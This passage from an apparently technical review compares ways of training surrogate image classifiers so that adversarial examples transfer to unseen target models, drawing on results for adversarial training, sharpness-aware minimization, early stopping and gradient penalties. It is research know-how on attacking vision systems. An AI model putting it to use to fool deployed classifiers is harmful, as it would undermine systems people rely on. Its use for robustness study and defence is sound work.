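Much as with classifiers, adversarial training helps, and increasing the budget to 8/255 loses part of the gain. The earlier method has a budget of zero, but it also lacks the new method's requirement that the two versions have similar features. When Malik and colleagues trained surrogates without that requirement, classifier accuracy was 29.6% for rotation and 27.1% for jigsaw, still far below the earlier method's figures, so most of the gain seems to come from the adversarial images.

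Attacks on vision transformers improved too, though by less. For the rotation task, the average accuracy of four transformers fell from 51.6% to 41.1%. The surrogate can also be trained without photographs. With one autoencoder trained on 79,000 paintings, the attack reduced the convolutional classifiers' accuracy to 17.8%, compared with 27.8% for the earlier method on the same paintings.

These budgets are not small compared with those used for the ImageNet classifiers. A limit of 2/255 allows an L2 length of about 3 on a 224 by 224 image, and ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 3 is already a worse surrogate for standard targets than ResNet-50 trained with a smaller one. But L∞ training is milder than this maximum length suggests, and a network that reconstructs images may respond to a given budget differently from one that classifies them. The experiment is better evidence that surrogates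 also improve and then worsen outside classification as the budget grows than it is for any particular budget.

### Surrogates beyond ResNet

Every adversarially trained surrogate classifier in these experiments is a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-50, and the autoencoders also contain residual blocks. Springer and colleagues used a single architecture because adversarial training on ImageNet takes so much computation. Both they and Zeng and colleagues used transformers only as targets, so the later peak for transformers applies to attacks that start from a convolutional network. A transformer surrogate might have a different best budget, or gain less from adversarial training.

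The best budget may vary even among ResNets. A given budget reduces a small network's clean accuracy more than a wide one's, so it may also affect their value as surrogates differently. The other networks that Salman and colleagues released cover the same ten budgets, so repeating the ImageNet sweep on them would require no new training.

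## Measurements of features, gradients and curvature

There are two main explanations for why transfer peaks at a small training budget. Springer and colleagues think that a small-budget surrogate relies on features that most other networks also use, so an attack on it changes features the target model responds to. Zhang and colleagues think that a small budget makes the surrogate's loss much smoother while reducing gradient similarity only slightly, whereas a large budget reduces similarity more and adds hardly any smoothness. Each group supported its explanation with measurements of the networks.

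### Copying the features of another image

A targeted attack could succeed by changing a few especially fragile features, or by changing most of what the target model computes from the image. Success rates alone can't show which. Springer and colleagues therefore ran a harder attack, in which the perturbed image has to imitate all the features of another image at once. As features they took the activations of the penultimate layer, which the final layer combines into class scores. The test has four steps:

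1. Choose 10 reference images and 990 starting images from ImageNet, all from different classes. This gives 9,900 pairs.
2. For each pair, perturb the starting image by up to 16/255 per value, so that the surrogate's activations come as close as possible to those for the reference image.
3. Feed the perturbed image and the reference image to the target model, and compute the cosine between its two sets of penultimate activations.
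4. Average the cosine over all pairs, and repeat with each of the ten surrogates.

With $h_F$ for the surrogate's penultimate activations, $x_0$ for the starting image and $x_r$ for the reference image, step 2 solves

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255} \left\|h_F(x_r) - h_F(x_0+\delta)\right\|_2.$$

A high cosine in step 3 means that images which look alike to the surrogate also look alike to the target model. These are the averages for six of the twelve targets:

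| Target model | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

For VGG16, the cosine rises from 0.333 to 0.528 and is back at 0.333 by a budget of 5. The cosine peaks at a budget of 0.1 for seven of the eight convolutional targets and at 0.5 for the other, ResNet-50 V2. For the four transformers, it peaks at budgets between 0.25 and 1, with CLIP's peak at the largest budget. At a budget of 5, the cosine is still above its starting value for all four transformers, but below it for six of the convolutional targets. The success rates of targeted attacks peak at about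 the same budgets.

There is no baseline from unperturbed pairs, so only changes along a row mean much. CLIP's cosine is 0.529 even with the standard surrogate, whose targeted attacks almost never succeed against CLIP, so CLIP probably gives a fairly high cosine to any two photographs. EfficientNet-B4 and ViT have similarly low cosines with the standard surrogate, but its targeted attacks succeed on 39.6% of images against EfficientNet-B4 and on 3.9% against ViT. An attack can evidently produce the target label without copying many features. Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks share few features, and that attacks between them work through a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features.

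Attacks can also copy features more closely while forcing the target label less often. At a budget of 1, all twelve cosines are higher than with the standard surrogate, but the success rate of targeted attacks has by then fallen from 77.9% to 67.0% for DenseNet121 and from 60.3% to 58.3% for NASNetLarge.

On CIFAR-10 the changes are smaller and the peak comes at a smaller budget. For VGG16, the cosine rises from 0.736 with the standard surrogate to 0.749 at a budget of 0.03, then falls to 0.638 at a budget of 1. The cosine peaks at a budget of 0.03 or 0.05 for all ten CIFAR-10 targets. The peak should have stayed near 0.1 if only the L2 length of the training perturbations mattered, and moved to about 0.014 if only the average change per value mattered. The observed peaks lie between these two values.

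The overlap may rise and then fall because small and large training budgets affect different non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, separates these features into two kinds. Some respond to small, highly predictive patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are bound up with the patterns behind robust features. Others respond to dataset artefacts that are independent of any robust feature. A small training budget might discourage reliance on the artefacts but leave the features bound up with robust ones, which standard networks also use. A large budget would remove those too. Springer and colleagues suggest the large-budget effect themselves, as speculation, but none of these experiments identified individual features and tracked their disappearance.

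A more serious limitation is that the feature-copying test is itself a transfer attack, with nearly the same method and the same attack budget as the attacks it is meant to explain. Anything that makes attacks from small-budget surrogates transfer better, including a smoother loss, would probably also raise these cosines. The test does show that the improvement covers the whole representation, but it can't show that shared features cause it.

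### Do robust networks learn the same features?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, compared networks without attacking one through another. A common way to do this is to run the same $N$ images through both networks and collect the activations in two matrices $R$ and $R'$, with one row per image. After centring each column, centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

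$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\|R'^\top R\|_F^2}{\|R^\top R\|_F\,\|R'^\top R'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

CKA can overstate how similar two networks are, as Jones explains in a blog post, *a better index of similarity*. If one network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails, both respond to the same photographs, because photographs of cats usually contain both features, and their CKA is high. To avoid this, Jones and colleagues start from an image of another class, such as a toucan, and change it by gradient descent until one network's activations match those it produces for a cat photograph. The tail-detecting network produces a toucan with a cat's tail, which the ear-detecting network will not recognise as a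 cat. Among nine ImageNet architectures with standard training, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on these inverted images.

On inverted images, more robust networks had more similar representations. Jones and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. They also found that a robust network's representations overlap asymmetrically with those of many standard networks, an overlap that an attacker would want in a surrogate.

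Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained two residual networks and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, each from two random seeds. With adversarial training, even different architectures responded similarly to most of the same changes. But the residual networks responded less similarly when one had standard training and the other adversarial training, as when a robust surrogate is used to attack a standard target.

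Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet they used the networks that Salman and colleagues released, with budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, and always compared networks with the same budget. All four measures rose with robustness on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the measure based on which images are nearest neighbours did so reliably. On inverted images, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets.

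Unlike their representations, the predictions of two robust networks on ordinary images agreed less often as the training budget grew. Some of this is unsurprising, because robust networks are less accurate and can make different mistakes. But when Klabunde and colleagues took the ImageNet networks trained with a budget of 3 and retrained their final layers from scratch for 30 epochs, agreement rose above that of standard networks, even though the new layers were less accurate than the old. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the final layer. Klabunde and colleagues advise against judging similarity by representations alone, and DenseNet121's high cosine and falling success rate at a budget of 1 illustrate the risk.

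This work only partly supports the shared-feature explanation. The similarity between robust networks keeps rising up to a budget of 3, so it can't explain a peak near 0.1. The smallest non-zero budget that Klabunde and colleagues tested on ImageNet is also already past that peak. The rising similarity fits the results for robust targets much better, since attacks on those targets keep improving as the surrogate's budget grows. The asymmetric overlap between robust and standard networks is the relevant finding for standard targets, but Klabunde and colleagues did not retest it.

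### Curvature and gradient similarity at each budget

Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness and gradient similarity on their CIFAR-10 and ImageNette surrogates, with three random seeds at each budget. For smoothness, they averaged the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian over a sample of images.

On both datasets the eigenvalue fell steeply at the smallest budgets and then levelled off, with nearly identical curves across seeds. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of several standard targets declined more gradually, and it kept declining after the eigenvalue had almost stopped falling. An attacker who raises the budget from zero therefore gets most of the available smoothness early and loses similarity mainly later.

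Adversarial training with the smallest budgets barely lowers the cosine similarity between surrogate and target. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between a standard ResNet-18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target is 0.141, and training the surrogate with a budget of 0.01 lowers it by 0.002.

These curves have the right shape to produce a peak, but they are not enough to predict where it should be. That would require knowing how large a change in the eigenvalues offsets a given change in the cosines, which appears to depend on the dataset, the target and the attack budget. The curvature measurements also describe the loss at the clean image, while a 16/255 attack ends far from it. Zhang and colleagues describe sampling the images from the training set, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the loss is flatter around training images than around test images. The same curves for images like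 those an attacker uses would be useful.

### How much of transfer the two factors predict

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well smoothness and similarity predict transfer across all their surrogates, which came from many training methods besides adversarial training. For each of eight targets and three attack budgets, they ran a linear regression of the success rate on smoothness and similarity, which together explained between 69% and 92% of the variance. Adding the surrogate's clean accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate itself raised the explained variance by at most five percentage points.

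The table gives each factor's correlation with the success rate, and the share of variance the two factors explain together, for the smallest and the largest attack.

| Dataset and target | Attack budget | Smoothness | Gradient similarity | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4/255 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 16/255 | 0.774 | 0.816 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 0.418 | 0.875 | 88.0% |
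| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 16/255 | 0.701 | 0.585 | 76.5% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 0.458 | 0.859 | 82.1% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 16/255 | 0.492 | 0.853 | 83.2% |
| ImageNette, Xception | 4/255 | 0.499 | 0.753 | 68.8% |
| ImageNette, Xception | 16/255 | 0.624 | 0.721 | 75.2% |

For every target, smoothness correlates more strongly with success at 16/255 than at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues sensibly suggest that a short attack stays where the surrogate's first gradient is still accurate, so success depends on whether that gradient suits the target model. In a longer attack the gradient has time to turn, so good initial alignment helps little unless the surrogate is smooth enough to preserve it. Similarity correlates less strongly with success at 16/255 than at 4/255, but while this decline is clear on CIFAR-10, it is slight on ImageNette and almost absent there for DenseNet121.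 Similarity is still the better single predictor in 22 of the 24 cases. The exceptions are Inception-v3 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, both at 16/255.

The regression explains less about the peak than the percentages suggest, because the surrogates differ mainly in how they were trained. Some training methods cut gradient similarity by two thirds or more and also produce surrogates that transfer badly, and these surrogates alone would produce a strong correlation. Within adversarial training, similarity gradually falls while transfer improves as the budget first rises from zero. A regression over many methods can therefore fit well without explaining the curve for adversarial training. A stricter test would fit the regression to the other surrogates only and then check whether it predicts the rise and fall in transfer for the adversarially trained ones.

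Gradient similarity is also nearly a measure of transfer itself. In Demontis and colleagues' formula, the effect of a small perturbation on the target model's loss is proportional to the cosine between the surrogate's and target model's gradients, so a correlation of 0.9 at 4/255 mostly confirms that the formula works. It doesn't explain why one surrogate's gradients resemble the target model's more than another's do.

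### Do off-manifold images cause the decline?

Zhang and colleagues answer that question by pointing to the training data, because they think many adversarial examples lie off the manifold, the surface on which natural images cluster. A larger perturbation budget in training lets the examples move further from the manifold, so the surrogate's training data resemble the target model's less. Their hypothesis covers any change in the data. If a surrogate's training distribution is far enough from the target model's, its gradients will probably match the target's less well than those of a surrogate trained on the same distribution as the target.

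They tested it with four common ways of altering training data, each at five strengths:

- Mixup blends two images, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels according to the patch's size.
- Cutout blanks out a region of the image and keeps the label.
- Label smoothing leaves the image alone and moves part of the label's probability to the other classes.

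Cutout lowered gradient similarity the least, with a slight drop on CIFAR-10 and no noticeable drop on ImageNette, where the surrogates started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The other three lowered it a great deal. Zhang and colleagues infer that altering labels changes the direction of the gradients more than altering images does.

They also measured similarity to VGG16 targets whose training was altered. The table gives the average cosines for ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, first with a standard target and then with a target that had the same kind of training as the surrogate.

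| Surrogate's training | Standard target | Target with the same kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.140 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.160 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 0.139 | 0.178 |

The Mixup and Cutout rows fit the hypothesis. Each surrogate matches a standard target poorly, but it matches a target trained the same way about as well as two standard networks match each other. CutMix and label smoothing fit much less well. The gradients of two networks trained with label smoothing have a cosine similarity of 0.022, far below the 0.141 for two standard networks, even though their training data come from the same distribution. Label smoothing seems to make gradients less alike in general, and a mismatch between surrogate and target can't be the reason.

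These results also give only weak support to an explanation based on off-manifold images. Label smoothing doesn't alter images, and Cutout, the only one of the four methods that alters images but not labels, has the weakest effect. Adversarial training also keeps the labels, so Cutout is the closest comparison, and Cutout's results are mixed.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' surrogates suggests that the benefit of small budgets may not depend on perturbed, off-manifold images. They trained it on clean images with a penalty on the length of the input gradient, which to first order is equivalent to adversarial training at a small budget. Its similarity to the standard target was 0.139, the same as for the adversarially trained surrogate, and its similarity to the adversarially trained target was 0.174, compared with 0.178. In 22 of 24 CIFAR-10 comparisons, its adversarial examples transferred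 better than those from the adversarially trained surrogate. These results fit the theory, but off-manifold images could still cause the decline at large budgets. Testing this would require strengthening the gradient penalty until it gave the same smoothness as a large budget, then checking whether similarity fell as far.

Penalising the gradients of the class scores, instead of the gradient of the loss, raised the cosine with the standard target to 0.185. Smoothness and similarity can therefore improve together, and the trade-off between them occurs only with some training methods.

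Label smoothing, one of the augmentations, made surrogates smoother on both datasets, but their attacks transferred much worse. At 16/255, even the mildest version lowered untargeted success on VGG16 from 90.6% to 63.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.7% to 27.6% on ImageNette. A smooth loss does little for transfer if its gradients point in directions that have little effect on the target model.

### Two explanations or one?

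The shared-feature explanation, about which patterns a network responds to, overlaps with the smoothness explanation, about the shape of its loss. The input gradient depends on the features, so if a network relies on an ear to classify an image, a perturbation along the gradient alters the ear. Fragile features also make the loss steep and irregular. A training method that removed artefacts specific to one network would therefore lower curvature, and an experimenter who measured only curvature would attribute the result to smoothness.

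Springer and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' on one point. If small-budget surrogates share more features with standard targets, their gradients should align better with the targets' gradients, yet Zhang and colleagues find that alignment is flat or falling from the start as the budget increases. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16 as the target, a budget of 0.01 slightly raises Springer and colleagues' feature-copying cosine, from 0.736 to 0.744, while in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the same budget leaves gradient similarity practically unchanged.

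The most likely reason is that the two groups measured at different distances from the clean image. Gradient similarity describes the attack's first step, while the feature-copying test covers the whole attack, by the end of which the perturbation may be exploiting quirks specific to a standard surrogate. A small-budget surrogate has fewer such quirks, so an attack on it could start in a direction no better than the standard one's and still change more shared features by the end. If this is right, the attack reaches the shared features because the surrogate is smooth. Measuring the cosine between the two models' gradients at every step of the attack, and not only at the clean image, would test this directly.

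The correlations cannot establish which property makes adversarial examples transfer better from these surrogates. Changing the perturbation budget used in training changes curvature, gradient direction and features together, and each group measured the quantities relevant to its own explanation, on different surrogates. Separating the causes would require changing one property while holding the others fixed. Label smoothing comes close to this, and it rules out smoothness as a sufficient cause. There is no equivalent case of a surrogate that shares more features with its targets but is no smoother.

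The later peak for transformers might also help distinguish between the explanations. Springer and colleagues could explain this peak by saying that transformers share fewer non-robust features with convolutional networks, so a surrogate loses less by giving those features up. A surrogate's smoothness is the same whichever model the attacker targets, so the smoothness explanation would require the surrogate's gradient similarity to transformers to hold steady, or even rise, at budgets where its similarity to convolutional networks is already falling. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity only to convolutional targets.

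## Experiments comparing small-budget adversarial training with flatness-based training

If small-budget adversarial training improves transfer mainly by making the loss smoother, other training methods that smooth the loss should improve it too. The natural comparison is with methods that seek flat regions in the space of weights, especially sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM solves over the weights the same nested problem that adversarial training solves over the images. It trains on unaltered images with their original labels, so it avoids the shift in training data that Zhang and colleagues blame for the decline in gradient similarity. The two methods also overlap, because adversarially trained networks tend to have flatter weights than standard ones, as Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) point out in *Going Further*. They compared the two as ways of training surrogates, having come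 to SAM through early stopping, a simpler way to improve a surrogate.

### Early stopping and the learning rate

Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, generated adversarial examples from them after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and tested these examples on ten fully trained target models per dataset. Transfer success peaked about one or two thirds of the way through training and then declined, although the surrogates' clean accuracy was higher at the end. The exceptions were two transformer targets on ImageNet, where success levelled off instead of falling.

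Transfer peaked just after a cut in the learning rate, the size of the training steps. On CIFAR-10, training lasted 150 epochs, with the learning rate divided by ten at epochs 50 and 100. The best surrogate for each of the ten targets came from epochs 51 to 55. To test whether the cut itself mattered, Gubri and colleagues trained five more surrogates, each with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer jumped just after the cut each time, though less at epoch 25, when the network was still in its initial phase of fast learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer plateaued without peaking.

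They also measured sharpness using the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most curved direction, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Both dropped abruptly at each cut, when transfer rose, then rose slowly while transfer fell.

Gubri and colleagues picture the loss as a valley. With a high learning rate, each training step overshoots the valley floor and lands on the opposite wall. Once the learning rate is cut, the steps are short enough to lead down. Further training then takes the network into a deep, narrow hole, where what it has learned is too specific to transfer well. They estimated how far every fourth update went past the minimum along its own direction, and the overshoot was significantly larger before the cuts than after. The evidence for the narrow holes is weaker, because cutting the learning rate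 also changes much else, including the training loss, so the matching curves are only suggestive.

### Does early stopping favour robust features?

Earlier researchers explained early stopping differently. They thought networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so an undertrained network relies more on robust features. This explanation is close to Springer and colleagues' account of small-budget adversarial training, so the test of it is relevant here.

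Gubri and colleagues trained two surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust features. Transfer from both surrogates peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, as it did with the ordinary surrogate. Under the earlier explanation, transfer should have fallen during training for the first surrogate and risen for the second. Gubri and colleagues also used an ordinary surrogate to attack one target trained on robust features and three trained on non-robust features. The same surrogate epoch gave the best transfer to all four targets.

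This is good evidence that early stopping doesn't work by exchanging one kind of feature for the other, though it doesn't rule out some exchange. The experiment uses transfer as a stand-in for similarity between features, and the effect of the learning rate is large enough to hide a slower drift towards non-robust features. It is also weak evidence about adversarial training, which directly penalises reliance on fragile patterns at every step. A small training budget could improve a surrogate by changing its features, even if early stopping improves it for another reason.

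### Training for flat weights

If sharp minima make poor surrogates, a method that avoids them should produce better surrogates than early stopping does, without ending training early. Gubri and colleagues tried seven such methods: SAM, five variants of SAM, and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from the last quarter of training. The table gives average untargeted success rates in percent over the ten targets, with an attack budget of 4/255.

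| Surrogate training | ResNet-18 on ImageNet | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, fully trained | 13.3 | 56.6 |
| Standard, stopped at its best epoch | 14.5 | 67.7 |
| SWA | 15.2 | 60.5 |
| SAM, radius 0.05 | 18.7 | 77.3 |

SWA helps only a little. Gubri and colleagues attribute this to SWA staying in the same basin (a broad low region of the loss) as the standard training run whose weights it averages, whereas SAM ends up in a different basin.

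SAM's radius is usually set to 0.05 for clean accuracy. When Gubri and colleagues tuned it for transfer instead, using a separate set of targets and images, the best value was 0.3, though their appendix gives 0.4. Large-radius SAM on a ResNet-50 raised average success on ImageNet to 48.8%, compared with 20.0% for early stopping, the largest gain over early stopping that they report.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On ImageNet, a large radius lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%, about the same loss that Salman and colleagues found for adversarial training with a budget of 0.1. Gubri and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that the best value for a ResNet-50 surrogate was the one used to train the targets. Demontis and colleagues' finding that stronger regularisation improves transfer therefore doesn't extend to every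 regulariser in deep networks.

### Large-radius SAM and small training budgets compared directly

On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 as Springer and colleagues, with a training budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they trained their own, with a budget of 0.025. They attacked every surrogate with 50 steps of the iterated sign attack, using only images that all the targets classify correctly. The table gives average success rates in percent at 4/255, and training computation relative to a full standard run.

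| ResNet-50 surrogate | Success, ImageNet | Success, CIFAR-10 | Cost, ImageNet | Cost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fully trained | 17.8 | 56.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Small-budget adversarial training | 49.7 | 62.5 | 4 | 8 |
| SAM, large radius | 48.8 | 85.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive SAM, large radius | 53.1 | 85.7 | 2 | 2 |
| LookSAM, large radius | 34.9 | 77.5 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

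The adaptive version of SAM scales its neighbourhood to the size of the weights. LookSAM saves computation by calculating SAM's extra gradient only once every five updates.

On CIFAR-10, SAM does far better than adversarial training, and even early stopping does better with about a twentieth of the compute. On ImageNet, SAM and adversarial training perform about equally well. SAM's compute advantage may be smaller than it looks, because these experiments use three or seven attack steps per update for adversarial training, and Kireev and colleagues found one enough at small budgets. But they studied robustness, and a surrogate trained with one step might not transfer as well.

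The overall result on ImageNet is a tie, but there are also large differences between targets. The next table averages Gubri and colleagues' results within three groups of targets. The first group contains ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and two close relatives, ResNeXt and a wide ResNet. The second contains VGG19, DenseNet-201 and two Inception networks, and the third contains the transformers ViT and Swin.

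| Targets and attack budget | Standard | Training budget 0.1 | SAM, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 2/255 | 12 | 24 | 41 |
| ResNets, 4/255 | 30 | 67 | 76 |
| ResNets, 8/255 | 59 | 93 | 95 |
| Other convolutional, 2/255 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Other convolutional, 4/255 | 13 | 49 | 43 |
| Other convolutional, 8/255 | 27 | 79 | 71 |
| Transformers, 2/255 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Transformers, 4/255 | 3 | 17 | 6 |
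| Transformers, 8/255 | 5 | 39 | 14 |

SAM produces the better surrogate for attacking networks with a similar architecture, but adversarial training works better for attacking other networks. At 8/255, attacks made with the adversarially trained surrogate succeed against ViT on 38.5% of images, compared with 9.1% for the SAM surrogate. Although the two surrogates have similar averages, an attacker who knows nothing about the target would probably prefer the adversarially trained one.

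The comparison may not be entirely fair to adversarial training. Gubri and colleagues tuned SAM's radius for the untargeted attacks they used, but took the training budgets from Springer and colleagues, who had looked for the best budget for targeted attacks at 16/255. The mismatch is clearest for very small attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attacks made on the surrogate trained with a budget of 0.025 fool nine targets on about 20% of images on average, compared with 27% for the standard surrogate and 47% for SAM. The small-budget surrogate probably withstands many attacks of this size.

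### Penalties on gradients

Zhang and colleagues compared a wider range of training methods. Besides adversarial training and SAM, they tried three explicit penalties, each added to the ordinary loss $L$ with a strength $\lambda$:

- an input-gradient penalty, $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, which discourages steep changes in the loss as the image changes;
- a Jacobian penalty, $\lambda\|\nabla_x f\|_F$, where $f$ is the vector of logits, which does the same for the class scores;
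- a weight-gradient penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2^2$, which favours flat weights, as SAM does, but looks only at the current weights and not at their neighbourhood.

The first two penalties differ in their effect on a confident network. Confidence alone shrinks the loss gradient, so an input-gradient penalty then has little effect, while the Jacobian penalty still applies in full.

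On CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks of size 8/255 against VGG16 succeeded 71.4% of the time with a standard surrogate, 82.7% with an adversarially trained one, 94.1% with one trained using SAM, and 96.6% with one trained using both SAM and the Jacobian penalty. On ImageNette, attacks of size 16/255 against MobileNetV2 succeeded 97.5% of the time with an adversarially trained surrogate and only 81.0% with a SAM surrogate. These examples are typical. The table gives the untargeted success rates for each dataset, averaged over the four targets.

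| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 81.1 | 11.3 | 27.1 | 59.1 |
| Small-budget adversarial | 57.0 | 86.9 | 16.6 | 58.1 | 97.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 59.5 | 95.0 | 22.7 | 67.9 | 96.1 |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2 | 94.1 | 26.5 | 69.8 | 94.8 |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 58.6 | 90.5 | 13.2 | 31.4 | 65.4 |
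| SAM | 75.9 | 97.1 | 19.5 | 52.1 | 86.2 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 61.7 | 96.7 | 28.6 | 78.1 | 98.6 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 81.0 | 98.4 | 33.0 | 77.3 | 96.8 |

When targeted attacks are included, SAM does better than adversarial training in all 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, but in only 10 of 24 on ImageNette. The weight-gradient penalty is the weakest of the non-adversarial methods, and barely better than standard training on ImageNette. Favouring flat weights is therefore not enough, and SAM must do something that this penalty doesn't.

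Gradient similarity seems to be part of the answer. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 surrogate and those of a standard VGG16 is 0.141. Training the surrogate adversarially with a small budget barely changes this, but SAM raises it to 0.196, and SAM with the Jacobian penalty raises it to 0.219. The weight-gradient penalty raises it only to 0.153. SAM also brought the surrogate's gradients closer than standard training did to those of networks trained with every other method Zhang and colleagues tried.

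Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for this, which they call speculative and don't test. Other researchers have shown that SAM approximates a form of Bayesian learning, which keeps a distribution of plausible networks instead of a single one. Attacking a SAM surrogate might then resemble attacking the average of many networks, whose individual quirks would partly cancel out.

### Why the ranking changes between datasets

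SAM raises gradient similarity but makes the loss only moderately smoother with respect to the image. Input penalties make it much smoother, especially on CIFAR-10, and so does adversarial training. In the regressions, smoothness mattered more as attacks grew, so one would expect SAM to be best for small attacks and adversarial training for large ones.

ImageNette's images are larger than CIFAR-10's, so the same attack budget allows a much greater L2 length. If length is what matters, results from both groups and all three datasets should follow a single trend when sorted by it. The table sorts the results for untargeted attacks by length and gives average success rates in percent.

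| Experiment | Attack budget | Largest L2 length | Adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 86.9 | 97.1 |
| Gubri and colleagues, ImageNet | 2/255 | 3.0 | 17.9 | 25.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 3.5 | 96.8 | 99.9 |
| Gubri and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.1 | 49.7 | 48.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNette | 4/255 | 6.1 | 16.6 | 19.5 |
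| Gubri and colleagues, ImageNet | 8/255 | 12.2 | 76.6 | 69.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNette | 8/255 | 12.2 | 58.1 | 52.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNette | 16/255 | 24.3 | 97.1 | 86.2 |

SAM does better against attacks shorter than about 6, the two methods are roughly level at 6, and adversarial training does better against longer attacks. This pattern is surprisingly consistent given how much else differs between the experiments.

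It also helps with a problem in Zhang and colleagues' design. They fine-tuned their ImageNette surrogates, but not their others, from pre-trained weights. If SAM works by finding a different basin, fine-tuning from standard weights may give it little chance to do so, and this alone could have reversed the ranking. They also used SAM with a radius of 0.2 on ImageNette, the smallest of the five radii they trained there. Both choices may well have weakened SAM's results. But Gubri and colleagues trained their ImageNet surrogates from scratch with a large radius, and SAM's advantage still turned into a deficit as the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255.

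The individual results on ImageNette at 4/255 are a harder test, because there a short attack meets large images.

| Target on ImageNette, 4/255 | Standard | Adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 22.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 29.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.6 | 15.3 | 12.8 |
| Xception | 8.7 | 15.7 | 12.8 |

SAM does better on VGG16 and DenseNet121, as predicted, and worse on MobileNetV2 and Xception. With targeted attacks of the same size, SAM does better on all four, but every success rate is below 10%. The trend across attack sizes is more convincing than the result at any one size. As the attack size increases from 4/255 to 16/255, SAM goes from 8 points ahead to 5 points behind on VGG16, and from 3 points behind to 20 points behind on Xception.

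The length of the attack explains a good part of the reversal, but not the split between targets. SAM does best on the two targets that the standard surrogate already fooled most often. The same is true in Gubri and colleagues' experiment, where SAM's advantage is concentrated on ResNets. SAM may remove quirks from a surrogate while leaving it dependent on much the same features, which would improve attacks on similar networks. Adversarial training would change the features too, and so would help more in attacks on networks that share few of the old ones. This is a guess, but it would account for both sets of results, which smoothness alone can't do.

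Combining SAM with the input-gradient penalty provides another check on attack length, this time using only CIFAR-10 and networks trained from scratch. Adding the penalty to SAM lowers gradient similarity to the standard VGG16 from 0.196 to 0.153 and should make the loss smoother, so it should hurt short attacks and help long ones. For targeted attacks, averaged over four targets, the penalty lowers the success rate from 38.5% to 27.1% at 4/255 and raises it from 94.0% to 99.0% at 16/255.

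A competing explanation for all of these results is that surrogates trained with input penalties or adversarial training resist more of the short attacks. Comparing success only on images where the attack fooled both surrogates would separate this effect from the effect of gradient direction.

### Combined surrogates and collected models

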